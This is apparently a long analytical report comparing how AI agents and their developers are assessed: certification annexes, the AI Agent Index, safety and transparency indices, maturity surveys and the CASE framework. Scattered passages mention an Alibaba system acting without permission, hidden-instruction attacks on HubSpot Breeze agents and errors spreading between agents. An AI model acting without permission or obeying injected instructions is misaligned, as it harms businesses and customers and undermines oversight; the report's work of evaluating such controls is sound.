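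The Cloud Security Alliance plans to publish more about the companies in its own scheme. In April 2026 it announced an annex to STAR for AI on catastrophic risk, with support from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. The Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* describes the risks as loss of human oversight, uncontrolled system behaviour and other large-scale, irreversible harm to society. The annex will identify relevant controls in the AI Controls Matrix, add others to fill gaps, and define the evidence and tests an independent assessor needs. Campus Technology gives the timetable for the annex.

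| Period | Planned work |
|---|---|
| June to September 2026 | Turn catastrophic scenarios into controls that auditors can check |
| October to December 2026 | Develop methods for validating the controls |
| January to June 2027 | Run pilot assessments and train assessors |
| July to December 2027 | Publish registry entries, benchmarking and a report on the state of these controls |

The annex could improve the evidence about agents such as a refund agent, even though they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Tests of whether people can interrupt a dangerous system could also work for a retailer's kill switch, a control that AIUC-1 treats as optional. The Alliance intends to focus on controls that assessors can test in production, which should give evidence of operating effectiveness.

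The registry will help buyers compare systems only if its entries are detailed enough. Entries that read only "passed" would be no easier to compare than two AIUC-1 certificates. If an entry named the system and its version, and recorded that staff stopped the system in 40 seconds during a test in August, a buyer could compare that result with another company's from the same test.

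## The AI Agent Index: comparing products by what developers disclose

Unlike a certificate, which a supplier has to apply and pay for, the AI Agent Index covers products whether or not their developers want to take part. Academic researchers compile it from documents that anyone can read. Each product's entry has a short note on every question, such as whether users can stop the agent. The index has no scores or pass mark. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Documenting Technical and Safety Features of Deployed Agentic AI Systems*, explain how they made the 2025 edition, which describes products as of 31 December 2025.

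### From 95 candidates to 30 products

The researchers asked three AI research tools to suggest important agents, which gave them 95 candidates. They compared the list with other databases, consulted two experts on the Chinese market, and then applied three tests.

| Test | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Agency (all four) | At least level 2 on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale; three or more tool calls without help; power to change things outside the chat and choose tools; ability to handle varied tasks |
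| Impact (any one) | At least 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site; a developer worth $1 billion or more; or a developer in certain industry groups or safety agreements |
| Practicality (all three) | Open to the public; usable without software engineering; general-purpose |

Thirty products passed: 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 business platforms. The retailer's refund agent would fail because it is one company's private system and does only one job. A product sold only for customer service would also fail the general-purpose test, although several business platforms on the list let customers build such an agent. Cursor, which holds an AIUC-1 certificate, was a candidate but isn't among the 30, presumably because the index leaves out agents that only write code. So a buyer can't count on finding a certified product in the index.

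### Who filled in the entries

The index has 45 fields for each of its 30 products, or 1,350 in total. Seven authors filled them in, each taking certain fields for all 30 products. One person therefore decided what counted as a stop function for every product, which makes that field easier to compare.

A second annotator reviewed every entry and disagreed with the first on 37 fields, or just under 3%. A reviewer who can see the existing answer may go along with it, so two people working separately would probably disagree more often. The team also had a language model search for errors and checked its suggestions by hand.

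The annotators read documentation, policies and published papers, watched demos, and sometimes opened an account to look at the interface, but nobody tested the agents. The annotators could therefore confirm that a developer describes a stop button, but not whether the button works. In the PCAOB's ranking of evidence, this is inspection of documents, most of which came from the companies selling the agents.

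Developers had from 12 December 2025 to 11 January 2026 to correct their draft entries. About 23% replied, and developers made substantive comments on only four of the 30 products. A developer with an undocumented stop function could have mentioned it, but the period included Christmas and New Year, and the lack of a reply doesn't mean that an entry was correct.

### Why the two editions don't show a trend

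The first edition, which Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, describe, covered more systems in less depth.

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 67 systems, 18 of them academic projects | 30 products |
| Fields per entry | 33 | 45 |
| Developers who replied | 36% | 23% |
| Entry when researchers found nothing | "None" or "Unknown" | "None found" |
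| Published safety policy or framework | 13 of 67 (19%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Some of the apparent progress in the last row may come from changes in which agents were included. The 2025 edition favours large companies, which are more likely than academic projects to have a policy department, and it dropped most of the academic projects. The selection rules also changed in other ways. Casper and colleagues left out IBM's watsonx because it had no meaningfully greater agency than an ordinary chatbot, while the 2025 edition includes watsonx Orchestrate.

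The questions also changed. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the researchers kept only nine fields unchanged, adapted 16 from older ones, added 16 and deleted eight. Measuring progress would require asking the same questions about the same products in both years.

The AI Agent Index website presents the 2025 edition as its latest, so that edition's entries were almost a year old by December 2026.

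### What developers document about controls

Eight of the fields concern safety, which makes 240 entries across the 30 products. The researchers found no information for 135 of these entries, or 56%. About 8% of entries in the other fields were blank, though fields such as the product's name and website lower that figure.

Business platforms had the highest share of blank safety fields, at 69 of 104 (66%), followed by browser agents at 24 of 40 (60%) and chat applications at 42 of 96 (44%). The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a press release from February 2026, puts browser agents first, with 64% against 63% for business platforms. No whole number out of 40 gives 64%, so somebody probably swapped the two percentages. The release also gives 198 blanks across the whole index, while the website now gives 227. Both use the same snapshot date,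 so an entry can evidently change without any change to the product.

The eight safety fields cover guardrails, sandboxing, the risks evaluated, internal safety results, outside testing, benchmark results, schemes for reporting vulnerabilities, and known incidents. Only some of these are controls. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the only product with information in all eight fields, and its entry under known incidents is a cyber-espionage campaign. A product with no known incidents might have a blank there. Counting filled fields would therefore be a poor way to score safety, even if every developer disclosed everything.

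The individual fields are more useful.

| Control or evidence | What the researchers found for the 30 products |
|---|---|
| Pause or stop | Documented for 20; four run autonomously with no documented way to stop them |
| Sandboxing | Documented for 9 |
| Guardrails | None documented for 9 |
| Action traces | Detailed for 10; summarised reasoning without detailed tool records for 6 |
| Internal safety results | 25 disclose none |
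| Outside testing | Documented for 3; no information for 23 |
| Vulnerability reporting | Scheme in place for 18 |

Some rows don't add up to 30. For example, the paper doesn't explain why four products are missing from the counts for outside testing, so the 27 products without documented testing can't all be assumed to have the same status.

The 20 documented stops also differ in how useful they are. On some business platforms, the customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. A retailer that did either because of a faulty refund agent would also lose the agent that answers delivery questions, so a manager might delay stopping the faulty one.

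Seven of the 13 business platforms document no sandboxing. They describe ways for customers to set up guardrails, but these offer no protection until a customer turns them on.

The ten products with detailed traces are the most useful to an employee who has to approve a refund or investigate one afterwards. For many business platforms, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs.

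### Two agent-specific system cards, or four?

A system card is a developer's published report on a system's risks and safety tests. Staufer and colleagues count seven products from frontier AI companies whose cards cover matters such as misuse and catastrophic risk. In two passages, they say that four systems have a card specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. But in their case study of ChatGPT Agent, they say that only it and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have one.

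The sample entry for Claude Code suggests an explanation. Under safety evaluations, it cites a section on agentic misuse in the system card for Opus 4.5, which Claude Code can run on. The count of two may therefore include only separate reports, while the count of four also includes sections about agents within a model's report. The paper doesn't say so. Another discrepancy is that the website's list of 30 products has three Gemini entries but none called Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

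The press release and the website use the higher figure. A buyer would do better to ask what the developer tested. Staufer argues in the University of Cambridge release that safety-critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as its model. A report on Opus 4.5 with one set of tools may be of little use for judging the same model with access to a payment service.

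### "None found" is not "none"

In the 2025 edition, "None found" means the researchers found no public information about an item, and "None" means they confirmed it was absent. For example, the entry for a stop function should read "None found" if the supplier never mentions one in its documentation, and "None" if it states there that users can't interrupt a run.

If *d* of *n* products have a documented control and *u* are marked "None found", the share of products with the control lies between *d*/*n* and (*d* + *u*)/*n*, assuming the documentation is accurate. For sandboxing, 9 of 30 products have a documented control. If the other 21 are all marked "None found", the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. Treating "None found" as "None" would present the lower limit as the actual share, although the researchers only established what the companies publish.

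The same mistake can produce a false ranking. Here are two invented suppliers, with eight controls each.

| | Documented | None found | None | Controls it may have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 to 8 |
| Supplier B | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 to 8 |
| Supplier B, after it answers questions | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

In the first two rows, A has disclosed more, but B may have more controls. Only B's answers can show whether it does. If a scored instrument such as the CASE maturity index counted undisclosed controls as absent, it would put A ahead before B had answered.

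If a developer doesn't mention a control, that is still some evidence that the product lacks it. Suppose 50 out of 100 products have a sandbox, and the developers of 30 of those 50 (60%) mention it publicly. Of the 70 products with no mention of a sandbox, 20 have one, or 29%. A buyer who started at 50% should therefore be more doubtful that such a product has a sandbox, but not certain that it lacks one. If 90% of developers with a sandbox mentioned it, the figure would fall to 9%.

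A blank is stronger evidence that something doesn't exist when companies readily publish that kind of information. A company has good reason to advertise a stop button. It may keep test results private because publishing them would help attackers, or share them only with customers, as Cursor does with its certification report. A blank is therefore probably weaker evidence of absence for test results than for a stop button.

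Summaries can easily confuse undocumented controls with absent ones. Gizmodo's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Running Wild Online With Few Guardrails* reports that five of the 30 agents "have no compliance standards", whereas the researchers had found none documented. Staufer and colleagues make a similar mistake when they tell policymakers that "most agents lack safety evaluations", because their data show only that most developers don't publish any.

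The index's instructions to annotators weren't entirely clear either. The standard markers include "None found", "Not applicable" and "UNSURE", but there is no marker for confirmed absence. The 2024 edition was even less precise, since "None" could mean that no information was available. Counts of "None" in the two datasets are therefore not comparable.

### One entry for all of HubSpot's customers

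HubSpot sells software for sales, marketing and customer service. Its Breeze platform lets a business create agents by filling in templates, and HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* lists one that resolves customer-support tickets. A retailer could plausibly use a platform like this for its refund agent.

Staufer and colleagues chose Breeze as a case study of the joint-product problem, in which the platform and its customer each control part of the agent. The table lists the main points of their account alongside questions only the retailer can answer.

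| Matter | What the researchers report about Breeze | What the retailer would have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Levels 1 to 3 while a customer designs an agent; level 5 when events trigger it | Does a complaint trigger a refund automatically? |
| Approval | On by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it | Did anyone turn it off for refunds? |
| Limits | Tool permissions and user roles | Can the agent reach the payment service? |
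| Stop | No documented option | Can staff revoke the agent's access to payments? |
| Outside testing | A test by the security firm PacketLabs, without published methods or results | Has anyone tried to obtain a false refund? |

Suppose one retailer keeps approval on and lets staff cut off the payment service within a minute, while another turns approval off and has no emergency procedure. Both would cite the same entry, which shows no stop option even though the first retailer can stop wrong refunds.

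The AI Agent Index also describes platforms by the most capable agent a customer could readily configure. Level 5 therefore shows what Breeze allows, and a cautious customer might never go above level 3.

HubSpot's own disclosure is no more specific to an individual customer. Its page lists 14 agents and cites the same three security and risk frameworks for each, although one agent answers customers and another suggests topics for blog posts. A buyer can learn from the page which guidance HubSpot refers to, but not what any agent is allowed to do in a particular business.

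Even facts about the platform can be hard to find. Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks* reports that PacketLabs found that overall risk was low but that HubSpot hadn't fully fixed vulnerabilities to hidden instructions. Adversa sells security services, so a buyer should ask HubSpot for the original report. If Adversa is right, the index's account of the test was incomplete or is now out of date.

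The joint-product problem is much smaller for ChatGPT Agent, because OpenAI controls the model and the software around it, and hosts the virtual computer it runs on. An entry for ChatGPT Agent can cover most of its controls, while one for Breeze necessarily leaves out those that the customer adds. Business platforms often leave guardrails to their customers, which may also explain some of the blanks in their entries, but not the missing tests of the platforms themselves, which only the developers can publish.

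### The case for keeping the record anyway

Staufer and colleagues began with questions that had no clear public answer, including who develops the most influential agents and what guardrails those agents have. They see the index as a baseline for later work and as evidence that voluntary reporting is inadequate. That argument holds even if developers have controls they haven't disclosed. If a government wants buyers to be able to check how developers tested an agent, 25 products without published safety results are a problem, even if the private results are good.

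The index also shows a shared risk that an audit of a single company would miss. Outside China, almost all the products depend on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. If an insurer covers ten retailers with ten different refund agents, one faulty model update could still cause losses at several of them in the same week.

Casper and colleagues decided against scorecards partly because developers could game them with superficial, selective disclosure. A company could much more easily write a vague sentence about "robust safeguards" than build a safeguard. The 2025 edition uses only written notes and links to archived sources, so readers can see whether an entry is based on a test report or a marketing page.

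These notes support field-by-field comparisons between similar products. ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, are both consumer products that can act on websites. OpenAI publishes safety evaluations of its agent and requires the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. For Comet, the AI Agent Index found no agent-specific safety evaluations, outside tests or sandboxing, and it reports that Comet continues without such approval once a task begins. A buyer can reasonably conclude that OpenAI discloses more and that its product gives users more chances to intervene. Finding out which agent makes more wrong purchases would require running both on the same tasks.

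A retailer choosing a platform can use the blanks as a list of questions for the supplier. It might ask whether staff can stop one agent while the others keep working, how long that takes, and whether the supplier will demonstrate it. Even a "no" is more useful than "None found", because it tells the retailer before launch that it must build its own way to stop an agent, such as keeping control of the agent's credentials for the payment service.

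## Company grades and maturity surveys

The AI Agent Index leaves readers to decide how much a missing stop button or test report matters. Other publishers make that judgment themselves and give each company one overall result. Some have experts grade the company from documents, and others survey its own staff. The best-known expert grades cover AI developers, so for the retailer with the refund agent, they describe the laboratory whose model its supplier uses, while the surveys cover companies like the retailer itself.

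### Seven reviewers and nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI developers on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

| Domain | Indicators | Example | Best and worst grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Outside testing before release | C+ to F |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks | B- to F |
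| Safety frameworks | 4 | Thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards | B- to F |
| Existential safety | 4 | A strategy for controlling far more capable AI | D+ to F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Quality of the whistleblowing policy | B to F |
| Information sharing | 10 | Publication of system prompts | B+ to D- |

The domain names can mislead. Three of the four indicators in the governance and accountability domain concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure and mandate. A retailer can learn almost nothing about how a laboratory controls its agents from a B in that domain.

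The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven academics and policy experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. Each letter corresponds to a number, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

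Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32, Z.ai 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed.

Some of these differences are too small to mean anything. If five reviewers graded each domain, one of them could add 0.01 to a company's overall score by raising a single domain grade from C to C+, which is the whole gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Two such changes would lift OpenAI to 2.30, the value of a C+. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its results table and a C+ in the accompanying text. Many changes of this size would not erase Anthropic's lead over Meta.

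The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how far the reviewers disagreed. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping grades consistent.

Strength in one domain can also offset weakness in another in the overall score. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing makes up for much of its D+ for existential safety. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, so an indicator's influence depends on how many others share its domain. If a reviewer weighs the indicators within each domain equally, each existential safety indicator is worth 1/24 of the overall score and each information sharing indicator is worth 1/60.

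### The companies that answered

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey and took the first five places. This may be partly because safer companies are more willing to answer questions, but the method also favours companies that respond. Their answers give reviewers more evidence to credit, and answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators.

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't submit answers. That doesn't mean its silence caused the fall. The reviewers also criticised large gaps in its risk testing and reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

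Reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence, a problem that "None found" also creates in the AI Agent Index. When assessing governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies either.

One reviewer objected that the current-harms domain was "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", because it relies heavily on benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute largely accepts this. It advises readers to treat benchmark results as a floor and plans to cover harms that are harder to measure, such as lost independence of thought. It also concedes that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. The trade publication eWeek warns business readers in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026)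 that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in production.

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the grades, wants them to create "reputational pressure" on companies, according to its two-page summary. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could have excellent safeguards and still oppose that policy. The outside reviewers limit the institute's influence over the grades, but the institute selects both the reviewers and the indicators.

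### A hundred points for disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) relies much less on judgement. It scores developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products run, on 100 indicators of what each company discloses. Every indicator has a written definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies.

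Giving every indicator equal points still gives more weight to subjects with more indicators. Twelve indicators concern how a company acquired its training data and nine concern computing power, so these two subjects account for a fifth of the score.

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 wrote their own transparency reports, and the team compiled information for the other six, partly with an AI agent whose findings it checked by hand. Companies could then clarify their practices and disclose more. Wan and colleagues write that a majority of companies submitted reports, which is true of the 13 they scored. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the share of all companies contacted as 30%, down from 74% a year earlier.

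Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, with an average of 40.69. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores depend heavily on the effort companies put in. That may be reasonable for a transparency index, since disclosure takes effort, but it would be a serious problem if a buyer used the scores to judge safety or control.

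The average had been 58 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the fall in its chapter highlights as "AI companies grew less transparent this year". Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing its computing and energy use. But the researchers had also changed the indicators, making several of them stricter, and added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall in the average.

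In October 2025, one author, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google, one of the companies in the index. The team states that it had finished all the scores by then, that Klyman took no further part, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

With fixed indicators, unlike with the AI Safety Index, two companies can sometimes be compared without agreeing on which indicators matter most. Anthropic satisfies all but two of the indicators that OpenAI satisfies, and others besides. If it satisfied those two as well, it would score at least as high as OpenAI under any weights. The two are a reward scheme for people who report AI faults and a policy on keeping and deleting data. A retailer whose agent handles customers' addresses might care more about the data policy than about most of the other 98 indicators.

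### How little the grades cover agents

Most of the AI Safety Index concerns how a company develops and tests its models, or how it behaves as a company. The indicator closest to agent controls covers monitoring and intervention when a developer uses its own models internally. Indicators on user privacy, security rewards, serious incidents and military use concern products after release. An agent's behaviour can affect a grade. For example, the reviewers considered an incident in which an Alibaba system acted without permission, and credited the company for its response. But none of the 37 indicator definitions covers tool permissions, spending limits or approval steps.

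The Foundation Model Transparency Index has 34 indicators on the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model. Its indicators on usage policies, usage data and the effects of a model after release are closer to deployment. Both indices assess developers, so neither can cover the limits a retailer sets on its own agent.

The two indices also rank DeepSeek and Alibaba in opposite orders. DeepSeek scores 32 for transparency and Alibaba 26, while the AI Safety Index puts Alibaba Cloud ahead of DeepSeek. Both rankings can be right because the indices measure different things and did so about six months apart. The retailer could use either index to decide what to ask a laboratory.

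### Companies that rate themselves

*State of AI trust in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) reports a survey of about 500 organisations, conducted between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or had expertise in them. McKinsey used their answers to rate each organisation in five areas: strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and the control of agents. The scale has four levels, from building basic practices to running a comprehensive and proactive programme.

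The average score was 2.3, up from 2.0 in 2025. About 30% of organisations reached level 3 or higher in strategy, governance and agent controls. Secondary accounts say agent controls scored lowest, at about 2.0. But McKinsey's own text gives 2.0 as the overall average for 2025, and it lists agent controls as one of three lagging areas without saying they scored lowest. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a proposed test of whether agents leave enough evidence for an audit, warns that such figures often spread through summaries whose denominators don't match the claim.

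The rise from 2.0 to 2.3 may also not be a like-for-like comparison, because McKinsey added agent controls to the model in 2026. If the overall average includes this lagging area, the average for the other four may have risen by more than 0.3. A different mix of respondents could also explain some of the change.

Other results are based on very few organisations. About 8%, or around 40 of the 500, reported an AI incident. Almost 60% of those, or some two dozen, described their organisation's response as "satisfactory or negative". McKinsey treats this as a sign of poor preparation, although "satisfactory" would ordinarily count as a good answer.

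Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) discloses more about its method. The firm surveyed 3,235 directors and senior executives in 24 countries and six industries in August and September 2025, and interviewed 15 more. The report prints the question and the number of respondents under most charts, so readers can see, for example, that companies rated their own preparedness on a scale from "not prepared" to "highly prepared".

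Deloitte's best-known result about agents is that 21% of companies have a mature model for governing autonomous agents, but it doesn't give the survey question or define "mature" alongside the figure. The same survey found that only 23% of companies used agents even moderately, so many of the others would have had little to govern. A company with one small trial might call its governance mature because nothing had gone wrong yet, while another might say it had no mature model because it had never needed one.

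### What pushes the answers up or down

People who run AI governance are the obvious ones to survey about it, but they are rating their own work. Companies with nobody in that job are also less likely to respond. An invented example shows how much this could skew the results. Of 1,000 companies, 300 have a head of AI governance, and 200 of those reach level 3. Only 70 of the other 700 do, so the true share is 27%. If half of the companies with a head of AI governance respond and a tenth of the others do, 107 of the 220 respondents are at level 3, or 49%. Surveying more companies would not correct this bias if the response rates stayed the same.

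Respondents also differ in what they mean by "mature". The head of risk at retailer A may call its governance mature because it has a written policy and a committee. Her counterpart at retailer B may say that its governance is not mature, because a drill showed that stopping the refund agent took 40 minutes. A would look better in the survey because B had examined its controls more closely.

Narrower questions reduce this problem. IBM reports that only 18% of organisations keep a current and complete inventory of their agents. An auditor could check a company's claim to have one by asking to see it and searching the company's systems for missing agents, but there is no comparable check on a claim to be "mature". IBM's figure and Deloitte's 21% come from different companies, so they can't be subtracted or combined.

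All these publishers sell advice or software to the companies they survey, and low scores help create demand. McKinsey found that organisations that spend at least $25 million on responsible AI have higher maturity and are more likely to report large profits from AI. It concludes that such spending is "a key enabler" of value, but the survey can't establish that, because large and profitable companies can more easily afford both the spending and the governance staff.

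Question wording can lean in the same direction. PwC (2025) asked 310 American business leaders to select the biggest benefits organisations can gain from responsible AI. Respondents could answer "None", but the published chart leaves those answers out. PwC's figures may still be accurate, but a question about benefits can't show whether the same leaders think the costs are greater.

A retailer could still use one of these questionnaires internally. If the same manager answers the same questions again a year later, the changes may reveal neglected work. Comparing that manager's score of 2.3 with a competitor's 2.6 is much less justified, because two people applied their own standards and nobody checked either score.

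### A simulation of maturity

In *Governing the Agentic Enterprise*, Acharya (2026) tries to connect maturity to results. Acharya proposes a model with five levels and 12 governance domains, which draw on NIST's AI risk guidance and ISO/IEC 42001. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a rival proposal, classes Acharya's model as a process maturity model because it measures whether governance activities exist and how widely a company has adopted them.

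Acharya is mainly concerned with "agent sprawl", in which a company loses track of its agents. Two departments may build agents for the same job, or staff may start one without telling anyone. An agent may be orphaned, with no owner after its creator leaves. It may also gradually collect permissions or pass work to other agents that nobody monitors. These patterns are useful even without the levels, because a retailer can count them. For example, a customer-service agent left over from last November's sale that can still issue refunds would count as orphaned.

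Acharya ran 750 simulations to test the model and describes the results as validation. The simulations covered five business scenarios at each of the five maturity levels, or 30 runs per combination if they were evenly divided. Simulated organisations at levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents and 94.3% less sprawl than those at level 1, and their rate of effective task completion was 32.6% higher.

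A difference in incident rates between company maturity levels can only be interpreted by knowing where the rates came from. A simulated company has no incidents until a programmer writes a rule that produces them. For example, the programmer might decide that a level 1 company stops 10% of wrong refunds and a level 5 company stops 97%. If the program then generates 1,000 attempted wrong refunds for each, about 900 get through at level 1 and 30 at level 5. Level 5 has about 97% fewer incidents, but that result follows directly from the two percentages the programmer chose.

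Statistical tests can't remove this difficulty. Acharya reports significant differences between all levels (p < 0.001) and effect sizes above 2.0 on a measure called Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average at one level − average at the other) / standard deviation

If a simulation produces an average of 50 incidents at level 1 and 40 at level 2, with a standard deviation of 5, *d* is 2. Halving the random variation in the program raises *d* to 4, and running the program more times lowers the p-value, but neither change adds information about real companies. These statistics show that the difference between simulated levels is large compared with the randomness in the simulation, and the programmer can set both.

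We can still learn something from a simulation if its rules don't already contain the answer. The programmer might specify only which controls exist at each level and how quickly reviewers work, then let incidents follow from how these interact. The simulation could then show that level 4 does worse than level 3 because its extra approval steps overload the staff. This would at least tell us what follows from the assumptions, and the finding would be stronger if the simulation used rates from real companies.

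Acharya's abstract mentions no measurements of real companies, and the maturity level was an input to the simulation. At least the direction of the link between higher maturity and fewer incidents was therefore very probably built in. The 96.4% shouldn't appear in a business case as the reduction a retailer can expect from moving up three levels.

The abstract also shows how a survey answer can come to be stated as fact. It says that, according to industry surveys, 21% of enterprises "have mature governance models" for autonomous agents. That matches Deloitte's figure, but Deloitte's respondents only reported having such models.

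### Levels that depend on evidence

Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, observe that maturity models for organisations rely on self-assessment, surveys, interviews or simulation. Their model, from the company Algen.AI, instead rates one released version of an agent. It covers 40 capabilities, such as whether a run can continue without limit and whether important actions need approval. Each capability receives a rating from 0 to 3 and a separate grade for the evidence supporting it, from documentation up to independent testing. An agent can't rise above the second of seven "stripes" until it has demonstrated its safety behaviour in actual runs.

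By this standard, the retailer's written rule about approving refunds above $100 could help its agent reach a low level, but a higher level would require records of the agent stopping at $101. Naik and colleagues applied the method to the code and documentation of 30 public agent projects, using language models as judges. Seventeen projects earned one stripe, and one project earned two. The method left the other 12 undetermined, rather than rating them low, because the judges' input lacked the necessary files.

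The researchers then measured how stable the levels were, which neither McKinsey nor Deloitte reports doing for its maturity figures. The judges reached the same result in 27 of 30 cases when they saw the same evidence again, but in only 11 of 22 when the selection of evidence changed. The judges came from one family of models, so their agreement may partly reflect shared tendencies. The researchers had also revised the rules after seeing the first results, and they say they haven't yet validated the levels. Even so, the lower agreement when the evidence changed gives a buyer reason to ask which files an assessor read before comparing one agent's level with another's.

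## The CASE maturity index: a score dominated by the weakest layer

The CASE maturity index rates organisations rather than single agents. It scores four layers of agent governance, and the lowest score counts for more than the other three together, so one weakness can keep the overall result low, as with Naik and colleagues' stripes. Srinivas Telukunta, Georgios Lilis and Lucio Baron published the index in August 2026 in *The CASE Framework*, with three studies of incidents, tools and companies that they present as validation.

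### Four layers, from one agent to a fleet

Telukunta and colleagues argue that companies govern agents with methods made for ordinary software, however many agents and people are involved. CASE instead assigns an older discipline to each scale. The name stands for control theory, adaptive systems, supervisory cybernetics and engineering operations. The questions about the refund agent are invented.

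| CASE layer | What it governs | Source of its ideas | A question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A single agent | Control theory, which keeps machines on target | What pulls the agent back when it strays from the refund policy? |
| Interaction | Agents that share memory, tools or messages | Research on markets, colonies and other complex systems | Can one agent's mistake spread to the others? |
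| Oversight | People and the agents they supervise | Cybernetics, the study of regulation | Can staff keep up on the busiest day? |
| Operations | All of a company's agents | Site reliability engineering, used to run large online services | Can the retailer detect and undo a bad update? |

As in Janssen's index, the paper's labels overlap: a company's "L2" could be its interaction layer or its overall maturity level.

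The control layer works much like a thermostat. It has a target (the refund policy), measures how far the agent has strayed from it, and corrects the agent. A guardrail should therefore send its verdict back into the agent's planning, so the agent can revise a step as well as drop it.

The central quantity for the interaction layer is *k*, the average number of further errors that each error causes. For example, one agent might write a wrong note about the refund policy, and other agents might then rely on it. If *k* is 0.5, 100 initial errors grow to about 200 in total (100 + 50 + 25 and so on). If *k* is 0.9, they grow to about 1,000, and if *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. The design target is to keep *k* below 1 even under the heaviest load.

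The oversight layer has an inequality:

human variety × gain ≥ agent variety

Variety is the range of situations that people can handle or that agents can create. Gain is the factor by which sorting, summaries and escalation rules multiply the staff's capacity. Telukunta and colleagues admit that agent variety is hard to estimate, but a count of unusual cases gives a rough idea. If two employees can properly judge 60 such cases a day and the agents produce 900 on the day after Christmas, the gain must be at least 15. Telukunta and colleagues offer the inequality as a test of the human oversight that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. They date that duty to August 2026, but the July amendment had already postponed it.

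In the operations layer, a company sets an error budget. If it wants 99.5% of 20,000 decisions to be right, the budget is 100 bad ones. As the budget runs out, the company reduces the agent's autonomy, perhaps by requiring approval for every refund. Telukunta and colleagues present this link between budget and autonomy as new, but four months earlier *Agent Governance Toolkit*, by a Microsoft employee (mosiddi, 2026), described free software that does much the same. If more than 1% of an agent's actions violate policy, the software restricts the agent until it recovers.

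The framework lists 36 types of control across the four layers. The kill switch belongs to the oversight layer, tool permissions to control, and traces and agent identities to operations. Conventional security, such as patching and penetration tests, earns no points because the framework assumes a company already has it.

### Can a strong layer make up for a missing one?

Telukunta and colleagues think a weakness in one layer makes the other layers' work harder. They illustrate this with a scenario that combines several kinds of real failure. An IT support agent mistakes a harmless sign-in for a stolen password and records the supposed theft in a shared store. Other agents read the entry and start locking accounts and isolating devices. Staff receive thousands of alerts, each plausible by itself, while the dashboards show every agent as healthy.

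Improving one layer can strain the others. A company with excellent automated deployment can add agents quickly, and the number of pairs that might affect each other grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while 20 form 190. If the number of supervisors and their tools stay the same, they will gradually become unable to keep up.

*CASPIAN* (2026) provides some independent support for treating interaction as a separate layer. It proposes a method for detecting attacks that spread from agent to agent, and its tests indicate that monitoring only messages can miss important signs of spread when the agents also have memory or tools.

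But the scenario fits the scoring rule less well than it first appears. Telukunta and colleagues note that every layer has a control that could interrupt the scenario, so it can happen only if all of those controls fail to stop it. The layers therefore back one another up, and a strong layer can make up for a weak one. Suppose 1,000 complaints contain hidden instructions. If the filter misses 10% of them and staff then miss half of what gets through, the retailer pays 50 wrong refunds. If the filter misses only 1% and there is no staff review, it pays 10.

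Other controls, such as an alert and a stop, work more like links in a chain, so a score dominated by the weakest part suits them much better than it suits a filter and a reviewer. The four CASE layers contain both kinds of relationship.

### From documents to a score

Assessors score each layer from 0 to 1 on five bands.

| Layer score | What the organisation must document |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the layer's types of control |
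| 0.25 | At least a quarter of the types, on at least some agents in use |
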